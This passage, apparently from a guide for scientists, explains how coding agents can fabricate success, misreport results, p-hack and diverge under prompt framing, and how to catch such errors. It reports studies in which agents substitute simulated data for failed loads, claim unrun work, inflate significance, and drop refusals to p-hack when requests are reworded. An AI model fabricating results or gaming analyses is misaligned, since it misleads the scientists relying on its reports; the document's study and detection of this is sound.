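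    """Load firing rates: untreated cells, treated cells."""
    try:
        rates = np.loadtxt(path, delimiter=",", skiprows=1)
    except Exception:
        rng = np.random.default_rng(42)
        rates = rng.normal([9, 12], 2, size=(40, 2))  # <-- NOTICE THIS
    return rates

rates = load_rates("firing_rates.csv")
print("Untreated:", rates[:, 0].mean())
print("Treated:  ", rates[:, 1].mean())
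```

If the line under `try` causes an error, Python runs the lines under `except` instead of stopping. The marked line then replaces the whole dataset with 80 random numbers, centred on 9 events a second for untreated cells and 12 for treated ones. The script prints two believable averages, and the drug seems to work. The invented difference of 3 is about 6.7 standard errors from zero (3/(2√(2/40)), using the standard deviation of 2), so a significance test would strongly support it.

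The number 42 fixes the starting point of the random number generator, so anyone who runs the script with the same files will get the same result.

Simulated data can be a reasonable placeholder while someone is building a program, but the agent fabricates a success when it reports the two averages as the laboratory's results. Without `try` and `except`, Python would have stopped at the "NA", and the scientist could have decided what to do about the missing value.

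### How often agents fabricate success

Qiu and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, measured it on 89 general computing tasks, such as setting up a shared folder or a website. They studied 1,794 runs by agents using seven models from 2025: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 Coder, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Devstral 2. The agents failed in 1,184 runs, and in 26% of those they claimed success with fake evidence. An AI model drafted the labels, but two people reviewed each failed run and made the final decision.

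That is about 308 runs, or 17% of the total. A user would mainly want to know what share of the apparent successes were fabricated. If every other failed run had ended with an admission of failure, that share would be 308 out of 918, or about a third. It would be much lower on easier work. If agents failed at only 10% of tasks and fabricated success in 26% of those failures, about 3% of apparent successes would be fabricated.

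Fabrication mostly followed failure rather than causing it. Zhao and colleagues identified the step in each failed run after which the agent never recovered, and 84% of the fabrication began at or after that step.

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 80%. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, carried out ten machine-learning research tasks, and an AI judge found that the reported results rested on synthetic or placeholder data in eight of them. With only ten tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%, and the researchers chose the tasks by hand. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how often the agents of late 2026 fabricate results.

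### Results for the newest models

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on harder work. Scientists, most of them connected with US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers. Nine agents each attempted all 15 and wrote up the results, producing 135 papers. An AI judge then checked each paper's integrity by comparing it with the agent's code and records. A single violation was enough to fail the check, and 114 papers failed.

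| Model | Papers that passed, out of 15 | Papers with numbers that contradict the records | Papers that claim work the agent hadn't done |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 12 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 14 | 12 |
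| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than earlier models from the same companies. But GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it graded its own papers. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Claude passed 12 of them, whereas the original judge had passed 6, so the pass rates depend on the choice of judge. The lead of OpenAI's models doesn't seem to, because they still did better when Claude graded.

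Many of the violations were milder than inventing data. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a paper that claimed 400 rounds of training when the log showed 320, and another that claimed ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. The judge found hard-coded results presented as computed ones in only 2 of the 135 papers, one by Kimi K3 and one by GLM-5.3.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers from 18 of these submissions by hand to find out where unsupported numbers come from. They set aside settings and other numbers that weren't results, which left 211. The agents' files supported 158 of these. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were misattributed, meaning they appeared in the files only as something else, and 6 didn't appear at all. After the researchers adjusted for how they chose the sample, misattributed numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones.

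One paper gave 0.045 as a method's error, but in the output files this number was the standard deviation from a different run. Other papers reported the result of a single run as the average of three, or gave the old method's score as the new method's. A scientist who searched the output files for such a number would find it and might wrongly conclude that it was correct. An automatic search of this kind accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

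The 81% may understate fabrication somewhat. One paper reported that a quantum circuit needed 1.57 times as many operations, and the only match in the files was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. The agent may have copied the wrong number, or the match may be a coincidence and the reported figure has no known source. A missing source does not prove fabrication, however, because an agent can calculate a number while writing and never save it.

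### Does training reward fabricated success?

*AI coding assistants are getting worse*, a guest article by Jamie Twiss published in IEEE Spectrum in January 2026, argued that newer models increasingly fail without any visible error. Twiss asked several versions of ChatGPT to fix a program that used a column missing from its data. Changing the code cannot supply the missing data. Older versions tended to point out the problem or add a check for it, while newer ones were more likely to return code that ran but gave wrong results. For example, a program can avoid the error by using row numbers in place of the missing column, but its results are then meaningless.

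This case report is based on one request and a small number of models, but its explanation is more general. If developers train a model on signals such as whether its code ran and whether the user accepted it, training will favour code that looks successful, including code that hides a failure.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that training gives a reward of 1 for an accepted result, 0 for an honest report of failure and a penalty of *c* for a detected fabrication. If 90% of fabrications go undetected, the average reward for fabricating is 0.9 − 0.1*c*, which is higher than the reward for honesty whenever *c* is below 9. The model doesn't need any intention to deceive, because training makes rewarded behaviour more common.

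Chen and colleagues found that when Claude Code couldn't get an experiment to run, it often generated results instead, even though its instructions forbade this. They suggest, similarly, that it had learned to prefer output that looks complete. The timing in Zhao and colleagues' study fits this explanation, since fabrication usually began once the agent could no longer succeed honestly.

But other explanations fit too. Qiu and colleagues suspect that instructions lose their influence over a long run, so an agent that follows the ban on hard-coded output at first may have stopped following it after hours of debugging. If so, repeating the instruction late in the run should help, whereas a habit learned in training might persist despite the reminder.

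Some false reports of success also look like plain mistakes. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that in 58 the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched them. It then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, but this program took its list from the first and so reported that 41 of 41 were complete. A misunderstanding is enough to explain such careless checking, though rewards for apparent success could also encourage it.

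The failures in SWE-bench Science are some evidence against a general habit of hiding problems. Of Claude Opus 5's 58 scientific failures, only 2 were repairs of the symptom alone, while 24 involved a wrong scientific idea. The improvements from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra contradict the claim that newer models are always worse. Training rewards could still explain the fabrication, because developers may have changed what they reward. Testing that explanation directly would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards and comparing how often they fabricate, which none of these studies did.

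### What a successful run can still tell the scientist

Running the code was the most common check among the 506 researchers who described how they verified AI-written code. This check works when a failure stops the program. Suppose 10% of data files fail to load. If the script stops whenever this happens, a finished run shows that the data loaded. But if the script falls back to simulated data, it finishes every time, and there is still a 10% chance that the data failed to load.

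Checking the output may not help much either, because the substitute values are usually plausible. The scientist can learn more by renaming the data file and running the script above again. If it prints the same averages, they can't come from the file. This test doesn't expose every fallback, since an agent may have generated the values once and saved them as an ordinary data file.

Human reviewers who read the papers in *MLR-Bench* noticed some fabricated results. One reviewer pointed out that one paper reported a score of 0.65 for random guessing, which should score about 0.5. The AI judge, which could also see the code and execution logs, found more cases. Chen and colleagues then used the logs to confirm how one fabrication had happened.

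### Signs in the execution log

An execution log records the commands an agent ran, the code it executed and the output it received, so it can show what happened between the first error and the final summary. The agent's response to an error is more informative than the error itself. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of the successful runs they studied included at least one error that the agent recovered from. In 92% of successful runs, the agent responded to at least one sign of an error while it could still recover, compared with 37% of failed runs.

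In the log for the firing-rate script, a reader would see an error about the text "NA", then an edit that added `try` and `except`, then a run without errors, but no step that dealt with the missing value. In the physics example, the log and scripts would show that the plotting program never opened a file produced by the simulation. Other warning signs are a results file that appears before the main computation has finished and a computation that takes seconds when it should take hours.

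Some failures produce no error message when they happen. In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder, but the command failed without any output. GPT-5 took the lack of output as success and built a whole website in the wrong place. The mistake happened at step 2, but the first error message came at step 23, so someone who read only the end of the log would have seen the error without its cause.

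Readers also need to compare a log with what the agent was supposed to do. The report that 41 of 41 runs were complete left out experiments in the original plan. To verify a reported number, a reader needs to find the run that produced it and check that the run used the right data, method and measure.

This takes time that many scientists won't spend on every analysis. The failed runs in the study by Zhao and colleagues had a median of 27 steps, which a person can read, but Kimi K3's research runs in *Into the Unknown* had a median of 4,409. AI tools can do some of this reading, but they also make errors. The records may also be incomplete. In *Into the Unknown*, 128 of the 135 submissions lacked files or records that the instructions required, such as a log for each training run or a plan written before the experiments began.

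## When AI analysts reach different conclusions from the same data

Even if an agent ran exactly the analysis it reports, with no mistakes in the code, the conclusion may depend on choices that no software test covers, such as which observations to exclude, how to measure the outcome and which statistical model to fit. Often several options are defensible.

### Two exclusion rules, opposite findings

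Suppose the laboratory with the nerve cells has 12 untreated cells with clean recordings. Four of them fire 9 events a second, four fire 10 and four fire 11. Of the 12 treated cells, four fire 4 events a second, four fire 10 and four fire 16. The recordings of the four fastest cells are noisy.

One analyst removes every cell that fires fewer than 5 events a second, because such cells may be dying. Another removes every noisy recording, because noise can create false events. Each applies the rule to both treated and untreated cells, but neither rule removes any untreated cells.

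| Cells removed | Treated average | Untreated average | Apparent effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | None |
| Slow cells | 13 | 10 | Raises activity |
| Noisy recordings | 7 | 10 | Lowers activity |
| Both | 10 | 10 | None |

In a standard *t*-test that allows the groups to vary by different amounts, each difference of 3 has a p-value of about 0.03. The two analysts could therefore publish opposite findings, both statistically significant and both from correct code.

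Whether the slow cells belong in the analysis depends on why they are slow. The analyst should leave them out if the electrode damaged them, but if the drug slowed them, leaving them out hides part of the drug's effect. The scientist has to answer this question of validation from knowledge of the experiment.

### How often human analysts disagree

In a many-analyst study, independent analysts answer the same question with the same dataset. In one published in *Nature* in 2026, 457 analysts reanalysed data from 100 studies in the social and behavioural sciences, with about five analysts per study. The Max Planck Society's *Analytical method has impact on the findings* reports that most of the 504 reanalyses supported the original study's main claim, but the size of the effect often differed considerably. All the analysts reached the original authors' result for only about a third of the studies.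 Experienced analysts disagreed too, and observational studies were less robust than experiments.

Requiring every analyst to agree is a strict standard. If each of five analysts independently had an 80% chance of matching the original, all five would match it in only about a third of the studies (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The chance that a single reanalysis agrees with the original is therefore much higher than a third.

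### Same model, same instructions

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, tested whether copies of one AI model, which have the same training, make the same choices. They used records of government appointments in a Canadian province. The models had to combine several files, identify reappointments, calculate rates and fit a regression. Cui and Alexander ran each of six models ten times with every combination of two prompt styles and four temperature settings, for 480 attempts.

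Runs with identical settings produced different estimates. Even at temperature zero, which should make a model's output repeatable, some estimates would have led to different conclusions. Most of the differences arose before the regression. For example, programs treated missing organization names differently, or put records in a different order, so that a different appointment counted as a person's first.

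Most runs still found no statistically significant relationship, which matched a human analyst's result. A scientist who ran the task once would probably have reached the same conclusion, but could not have known whether that run was an exception. Unlike coding agents, the models wrote their code without seeing any results.

In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 Claude Code agents independently analyzed ten years of trading data for SPY, a fund that tracks the American stock market. A hundred agents ran the model Sonnet 4.6 and fifty ran Opus 4.6. Each agent answered six questions about how the market had changed.

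One question was whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6% a year. Both can be true, because dollar volume is the number of shares traded multiplied by their price, so it can rise while share volume falls if the price rises fast enough. The agents disagreed because "volume" in the question could mean either measure.

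Another question used a precisely defined measure, the gap between the best available buying price and the best available selling price. All 150 agents found that this gap had narrowed, and the middle half of their estimates fell within a range of 0.43 percentage points. A precise request can therefore remove much of the variation, but only if the scientist knows which words need defining.

### Telling the agent what to expect

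In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) varied the model and the persona, a description in the prompt of the attitude the AI analyst should take. They used four models from Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family, and three datasets, one on red cards in soccer, one on television news and political views, and one from METR's 2025 trial of software developers. An AI auditor read the full record of each of the 4,946 runs and rejected those with serious faults, such as invented results or estimates of the wrong quantity.

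| Persona | What the prompt conveyed | Runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | No expectation | 23% |
| Skeptical | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Enthusiastic | The hypothesis is true and a paper depends on it | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search for the most supportive analysis one can defend | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | The same, but success matters more than the method | 57% |

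The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the strongest confirmation-seeking persona than with the skeptical one, depending on the dataset. Expecting the hypothesis to be true or false made much less difference than searching for support. The auditor's rejections narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models that did the analyses, and may have overlooked some of the same problems they did.

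*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, July 2026) reports a larger effect of belief alone. Claude Code agents running Sonnet 4.6 studied four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each prompt stated a belief in one short paragraph and told the agent to analyse the data rigorously, but did not ask for a particular result. Every agent then fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report.

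In an earlier study of the immigration question, the average estimates of human teams that favoured immigration and teams that opposed it differed by 0.028. The gap between agents with opposing beliefs was 0.020, or 72% of the human gap when calculated from unrounded figures. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with welfare attitudes, the agents' choices still produced a gap of 0.008.

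The agents' records show that opposing agents got nearly the same results in the first round, and that their results diverged as they decided what to try next. When two of them saw similar negative estimates, the anti-immigration agent took these as evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the estimates, and planned to adjust for them. At the end, agents also tended to report a model that fit their belief better than their average model did.

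Reading the final reports would have revealed little of this. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reported analyses, and a majority of human reviewers found none in 31 of a sample of 40. The reviewers saw only a summary of each analysis, about as detailed as a journal article, so they could not have caught mistakes in the code. They also often disagreed with one another, which makes a pass from any one of them weaker evidence that an analysis was sound.

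In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, by contrast, an anti-immigration prompt barely changed the estimates from 20 runs each of Claude Code and Codex. Differences in procedure may explain why. That comparison averaged across all the models each run had fitted, so it left out the decision about which one to report. Miao and colleagues also had their agents search for ten rounds, and belief had almost no effect in the first round. If so, a scientist who mentions a favourite hypothesis risks little in a short, fixed analysis but more in a long, open-ended one.

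### Asking for a significant result

P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, then reporting that analysis as if it had been planned from the start. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions to test whether agents would do this. The agents refused explicit requests to p-hack, but rewording the request as a legitimate question about method could get past the refusals. Miao and colleagues describe similar results from earlier experiments, in which neutral prompts, or prompts that only suggested a direction, shifted the estimates modestly, while explicit instructions could make agents inflate them.

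*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helped staff analyse experiments comparing versions of a product. In several sessions, it recommended p-hacking techniques such as dropping days with unfavourable results. One user asked whether there were "any valid reasons we can justify removing this date". A scientist could ask that in good faith, since a broken sensor is a valid reason to remove a day. But removing days becomes p-hacking when the scientist looks for broken sensors only on days with unwelcome results.

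Prompts that pressure agents to match a known answer can also lead to fabrication. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, such prompts led both Claude Code and Codex to abandon their correct judgment that an analysis could not be completed. They used numbers from the published paper to fill the gaps with plausible but wrong output.

In the newest study, *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four recent agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". An analysis fixed in advance would give a p-value of 0.05 or less about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a p-value that low 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time. The highest rate among the four agents was 98%.

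If there is no real effect, *k* independent tests will produce at least one p-value below 0.05 with probability 1 − 0.95^*k*. For *k* = 15 this is 54%, and for *k* = 41 it is 88%. The agents' tests were not independent, so these figures do not estimate how many tests they ran, but they show that an ordinary amount of searching is enough to produce such a p-value. Nobody had asked the agents to cheat, but the request did reward finding something. A scientist who asks a specific question should expect fewer false findings.

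Some agents tried to correct their p-values for the number of analyses they had run. Gunsilius and colleagues found that this didn't solve the problem, because the agents had also chosen which analyses to count after seeing the data.

### What a single run leaves out

A scientist who runs an agent once gets an estimate and a confidence interval. The interval accounts for chance in the sample but not for the choice of analysis. For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues found that the middle 95% of estimates from 4,392 analyses that had passed review spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval. That range included both positive and negative estimates, although 71% were negative.

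A scientist who runs an AI agent only once can't tell whether another run would have given a different answer, or whether the wording of the request influenced the result. The final script also may not show how many analyses the agent tried first.

Careful supervision may not help as much as scientists expect. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 people who practise causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) analyse a dataset with a coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, and participants didn't know about the coin flip.

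Participants followed the agent's preference on 86% of these decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. Since both options were defensible, this doesn't show that participants made mistakes. But a second team with another agent could have made different choices, and both teams might have described their choices as the result of human judgment.

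### What repeated runs can show

Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis several times, with models from at least two companies, and looking at the spread of results. Doing so would have quickly exposed the ambiguity in Gao and Xiao's question about trading volume. The scientist could then decide whether the research question concerns volume in dollars or in shares.

A few runs can miss a less common alternative. If one run in ten would reverse the conclusion, five independent runs will all miss the reversal 59% of the time, and 20 runs will all miss it 12% of the time. Running an analysis 20 times is realistic in many cases, since each of Miao and colleagues' agents took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

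Repeating an analysis can also show how much its written method leaves open. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team from the soccer study and let them depart from it where they thought this was justified. The AI analysts' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the undocumented choices mattered little for that analysis. A wide spread would have shown that the team needed to describe its method in more detail.

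Miao and colleagues use repeated runs to measure how unusual a published result is. Its m-value is twice the share of acceptable analyses that fall at least as far out on the same side of the distribution. If 2% of analyses give an estimate at least as high as the published one, the m-value is 0.04. Among the human analyses of immigration, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if people had picked at random from the agents' analyses. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting. But humans may also use reasonable methods that agents rarely try, which would make their results look extreme even without selective reporting. About a fifth of the human analyses used methods that no agent used.

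Gunsilius and colleagues instead use repetition to correct a p-value. They draw random subsamples of the data, run the agent's finished script on each one, and sort them by whether the p-value is at most the one originally reported, *p*. They then have the agent start afresh on some subsamples from each pile and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. If it does so at rate *a*₁ when the analysis looks that favourable and *a*₀ otherwise, then

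corrected p-value = *p* *a*₁ / (*p* *a*₁ + (1 − *p*) *a*₀).

Suppose the agent reports *p* = 0.03 and chooses the same analysis on 60% of the favourable subsamples and 20% of the others. The corrected p-value is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.194), or about 0.085, so the result is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. If the agent chose the analysis equally often on both kinds of subsample, the p-value would stay at 0.03.

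In simulations, this method brought the rate of false findings close to 5%. It also revealed selective choices of analysis that would not have been apparent from an agent's own account. On data from a published study of immigration, the model GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. The method assumes that the agent describes its analyses accurately and that the scientist wrote the prompt without looking at the results, so it can't correct for someone who keeps rewording a request until they get a result they like.

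Repeated runs also tempt scientists to pick the best result instead of reporting the spread. Readers can't tell whether a scientist with 20 results did this unless the scientist keeps the other 19.

Even an honest report of the spread of results may not settle the question. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a blog post about running many versions of an analysis with Claude Code, asks, "What exactly do I conclude on the basis of this glorified robustness analysis?" Averaging the results often won't help. The average of Gao and Xiao's 150 estimates of growth in trading volume would be roughly 1.8% a year, which is wrong for both dollar volume and share volume.

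### When every run agrees

Agreement is also hard to interpret, since similar models may all make the same choice for the same bad reason. All 50 of Gao and Xiao's Opus agents measured market efficiency with the variance ratio, while 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation. Someone who ran only Opus might have thought there was no serious alternative. Both models also fitted a straight-line trend every time, and none of the 150 agents analysed changes from one period to the next, which human researchers often do.

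Letting agents learn from each other can produce agreement without better evidence. When Gao and Xiao's agents received written criticism from AI reviewers, the spread of their estimates hardly changed. When the agents saw the five highest-rated reports, 62 of the 87 that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio. Gao and Xiao describe this as imitation, because agents switched whether or not the analysis justified it. The scientist should therefore keep runs separate, including their files, because agents that shared a file system in a trial run could read each other's reports.

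Models from different companies can also share errors, so using a second provider reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example of fertilized plots, an agent treated ten measurements from each plot as if they were independent. If 20 agents all did this, they would report the same small p-value, and their agreement would make the mistake look like a robust result. A scientist who knows how the measurements were taken could catch the mistake by asking a single agent how many independent plots its test assumes.

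## Tests that can expose errors without reading the code

A scientist can test a program by running it on a case whose correct answer is known from another source, such as a hand calculation, an older program or a theorem. This can expose a mistake that every run repeats, which rerunning the analysis would miss. None of these tests requires reading the code, although some require a good deal of mathematics.

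### A single spike

A known-answer test runs code on an input, often simulated, for which the scientist already knows the correct result. For the script that counts nerve pulses, a useful input is a unit impulse, a recording that is zero everywhere except for one measurement of 1. If the script smooths the signal by averaging over *w* measurements, every window that contains the 1 has an average of 1/*w*, so the smoothed signal should have a plateau at exactly that height.

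At 20,000 measurements a second, a 5-millisecond window covers 100 measurements, so the height should be 0.01. A script that treats the 5 as a number of measurements gives 0.2. A window of twice the correct length, like the one a doctoral student accepted from ChatGPT, gives half the correct height, 0.005. These differences are far too large to be rounding errors.

The student's program also never merged events that came too close together. If events less than 10 milliseconds apart should count as one, then events at 100 and 108 milliseconds should give one event, and events at 100 and 112 milliseconds should give two. The second case matters because a program that merged everything would pass the first. In Python, both tests take a few lines:

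```python
import numpy as np

def test_smoothing():
    signal = np.zeros(2001)
    signal[1000] = 1.0
    result = smooth(signal, window_ms=5, rate_hz=20000)
    assert np.isclose(result.max(), 1 / 100)

def test_merging():
    assert len(merge([100, 108], gap_ms=10)) == 1
    assert len(merge([100, 112], gap_ms=10)) == 2
```

Each `assert` stops the program with an error if the statement after it is false. An AI assistant can write this code, as long as the scientist supplies the inputs and the numbers 1/100, 1 and 2. Choosing these values takes knowledge of the experiment and some arithmetic, but no training in software.

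A test needs an input for which the likely mistakes would change the answer. A recording that equals 1 throughout still equals 1 after smoothing, whatever the window's length, so it can't expose a wrong window length. The regression program from *Better Code, Better Science* left out the intercept. The points (1, 11), (2, 12) and (3, 13) expose that error, because the program should return an intercept of 10 and a slope of 1. Points on the line *y* = 2*x* would not expose it, because the slope is 2 with or without an intercept.

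In the same chapter, GitHub's Copilot also left out the intercept when given the same request. In another trial, one of GPT-4o's ten answers to the regression request was a function that averages a list of numbers. Testing with the three points would have exposed all of these errors.

The spike test still misses some errors. A window that covers only earlier samples gives the right height but delays every pulse by about 2.5 milliseconds, which matters if the scientist compares the pulses with a stimulus. A spike in the middle of the recording also does not test how the code handles the two ends. No test of this kind can show that 5 milliseconds was a sensible choice for cells that fire in bursts.

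### Deciding on the answer first

The scientist should write down the expected answer before looking at the code or its output. Someone who sees a height of 0.005 first can easily find a reason it might be right. The expected answer also should not come from the AI's own code, a mistake made by one of the analysts in Gu and colleagues' study.

Writing the expected answer first can also reveal that the request was incomplete. Suppose three events occur at 100, 108 and 116 milliseconds, and the program should merge events that are close together. If it compares each event with the one just before it, all three merge and count as one. If it compares each event with the first of its group, the third is 16 milliseconds away, too far to merge, and the count is two. A scientist who has to write down the expected count will notice this choice and can make it before the AI agent does.

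It also helps to keep the tests where the agent can't change them, or at least to compare the test files before and after its work, as Poldrack did.

### Running the analysis on noise

A dataset with no real patterns is another input with a known answer. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes filling a dataset with random numbers for five demographic characteristics and six measures of behaviour in 100 people, then asking Claude Code to find interesting patterns. The agent reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities (*p* = 0.019) and drew a graph of the trend.

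The agent withdrew the finding when Kucharski pointed out that it had made many comparisons. It said it had run about 25 tests and that none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. With 25 independent tests on pure noise, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 72%.

Kucharski then opened a new session with the same data. The agent reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men (*p* = 0.0001), and that the link between screen time and exercise reversed with age. It explained why each finding mattered, in one case for public health advice. The difference between women and men would have remained significant after a correction for 25 tests, since 25 × 0.0001 is 0.0025. Kucharski doesn't say whether bad luck, a much longer search or an unsuitable test produced such a small p-value, but anyone who knew that the data were noise could reject the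 finding without knowing the cause.

This is one person's demonstration, but Gunsilius and colleagues found the same weakness in a larger experiment with simulated data. Both tested open-ended requests, but a scientist can also test a finished script on noise, including one that performs a single planned analysis.

The ecology student's script treated ten measurements from each of 40 plots as 400 independent ones. The student can expose this error by shuffling the labels "fertilized" and "unfertilized" among the plots, which removes any real effect, and running the script again. Over many shuffles, a sound script should return *p* < 0.05 about 5% of the time. This script will do so about 40% of the time because its standard errors are too small by a factor of 2.3. Twenty shuffles would give about eight false findings instead of one.

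However, the student has to shuffle the labels among whole plots. Shuffling them among the 400 individual measurements breaks the link between measurements from the same plot, and the faulty script then passes. Using noise tests therefore requires some statistical knowledge, mainly about which observations belong together.

For the pulse-counting script, the scientist can use a recording of pure electrical noise. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve and the threshold is half the noise's standard deviation. Averaging over 100 measurements makes the noise ten times smaller, so the script should find only about one false event in ten minutes. If the script averages over only 5 measurements, it will find more than a thousand false events a second.

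A noise test can't reveal an error that hides real effects. A script that reads the wrong column, for example, finds no effect in noise and so passes the test. To catch such an error, the scientist can add a known effect to the noise, such as 3 extra events a second in the treated cells, and see whether the script reports a difference of about 3.

### Comparison with an older program

Many laboratories already have a program they trust, though it may be written in an older language or be too slow for new data. They can run it and the AI-written program on the same input and compare the results. In the eight projects that OpenAI described, the most successful checks of an agent's work included comparing output with earlier output for an exact match, comparing it with an existing tool's results, and using simulated data for which the correct answers were set in advance. The agents often produced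 a first version quickly, but tracking down small numerical differences took much longer.

A small difference between two results can come from a difference in formulas. R's standard deviation function divides by *n* − 1, whereas NumPy's, in Python, divides by *n* unless the user specifies otherwise. For 12 cells, R's answer is larger by a factor of √(12/11), or about 4%. A scientist who sees this gap and then decides that 5% is close enough has accepted a different formula without knowing it. Scientists should therefore choose the tolerance before comparing the results.

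Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, advises caution when comparing the results of two programs, because agreement with a program that nobody has verified proves little, especially if one program is partly based on the other. This is a particular risk when an agent has translated the old program into a new language, since a faithful translation keeps the old mistakes. The comparison also can't test anything that only the new program does.

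Matching past data has a similar weakness. If a pharmacy has always had two clerks, an AI-written simulation of its queue could ignore the number of clerks and still reproduce last year's waiting times very well, but it would wrongly predict that a third clerk makes no difference. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that judges whether to trust an AI-written simulation's answer to a particular what-if question. The researchers compared the simulations' answers with independently checked ones for manufacturing, computer operations, pharmacies and loan applications. On programs that two Claude models had written for one platform, the tool removed 97.6% of the wrong answers while accepting 80.1% of all answers.

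### Choosing a solution, then finding its problem

Programs that solve differential equations are harder to test, because the equations that interest scientists rarely have a solution anyone can write down. The method of manufactured solutions avoids this difficulty by having the tester pick a solution first, then work out which problem it solves.

A simple example is −*u*″ = *f* between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, where *u*″ is the second derivative of *u*. The function *u* might be the steady temperature along a rod, and *f* the heat supplied at each point. Suppose the tester chooses *u* = *e*ˣ. Its second derivative is also *e*ˣ, so *f* must be −*e*ˣ. The temperature at the left end must be *e*⁰ = 1, and the slope at the right end must be *e*, about 2.718. The tester gives the program *f* and these two boundary values, then compares the program's answer with *e*ˣ. It doesn't matter that no real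 rod behaves this way, because the test concerns only the mathematics.

The program's answer won't match exactly even if the code is perfect. It divides the rod into steps of length *h* and replaces *u*″ at each point with

(*u*ᵢ₋₁ − 2*u*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ₊₁)/*h*²,

which is only an approximation. What the tester can predict is how fast the error shrinks. For a method of order *p*, the error is roughly *Ch*ᵖ for some constant *C*, so halving *h* divides it by 2ᵖ. The observed order is therefore

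*p* = log₂(error at *h* / error at *h*/2).

The formula above is second-order, so a correct program should give a *p* near 2.

Now suppose that the code handles the right end carelessly. It computes the slope there from the last two points, as (*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁)/*h*. For a smooth function, this equals

*u*′(1) − (*h*/2)*u*″(1) + (*h*²/6)*u*‴(1) − …

The term with *h*/2 makes the approximation first-order, which makes the whole solution less accurate. A correct program could instead use the second-order three-point formula (3*u*ₙ − 4*u*ₙ₋₁ + *u*ₙ₋₂)/(2*h*). The first two columns below give the errors for each version. The last column gives the errors when the faulty version is tested with a different solution, *u* = sin(π*x*).

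| Step *h* | Correct code, *e*ˣ | Faulty code, *e*ˣ | Faulty code, sin(π*x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00924 | 0.1322 | 0.0259 |
| 0.05 | 0.00239 | 0.0670 | 0.00646 |
| 0.025 | 0.00061 | 0.0337 | 0.00162 |
| Observed order, last two steps | 1.98 | 0.99 | 2.00 |

*Errors are absolute values at* x *= 1.*

With *e*ˣ, the observed order of about 1 exposes the fault. Other checks would probably miss it. At the smallest step, the answer is off by only 0.034 out of 2.718, or about 1%, so a plot would look fine, and the error keeps shrinking as the steps get smaller. Roy ranks four ways of checking such code from least to most rigorous: an expert's judgment of the output, the size of the error, whether the error shrinks, and whether it shrinks at the predicted rate, which is the only check sure to catch this fault.

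### A solution that hides the fault

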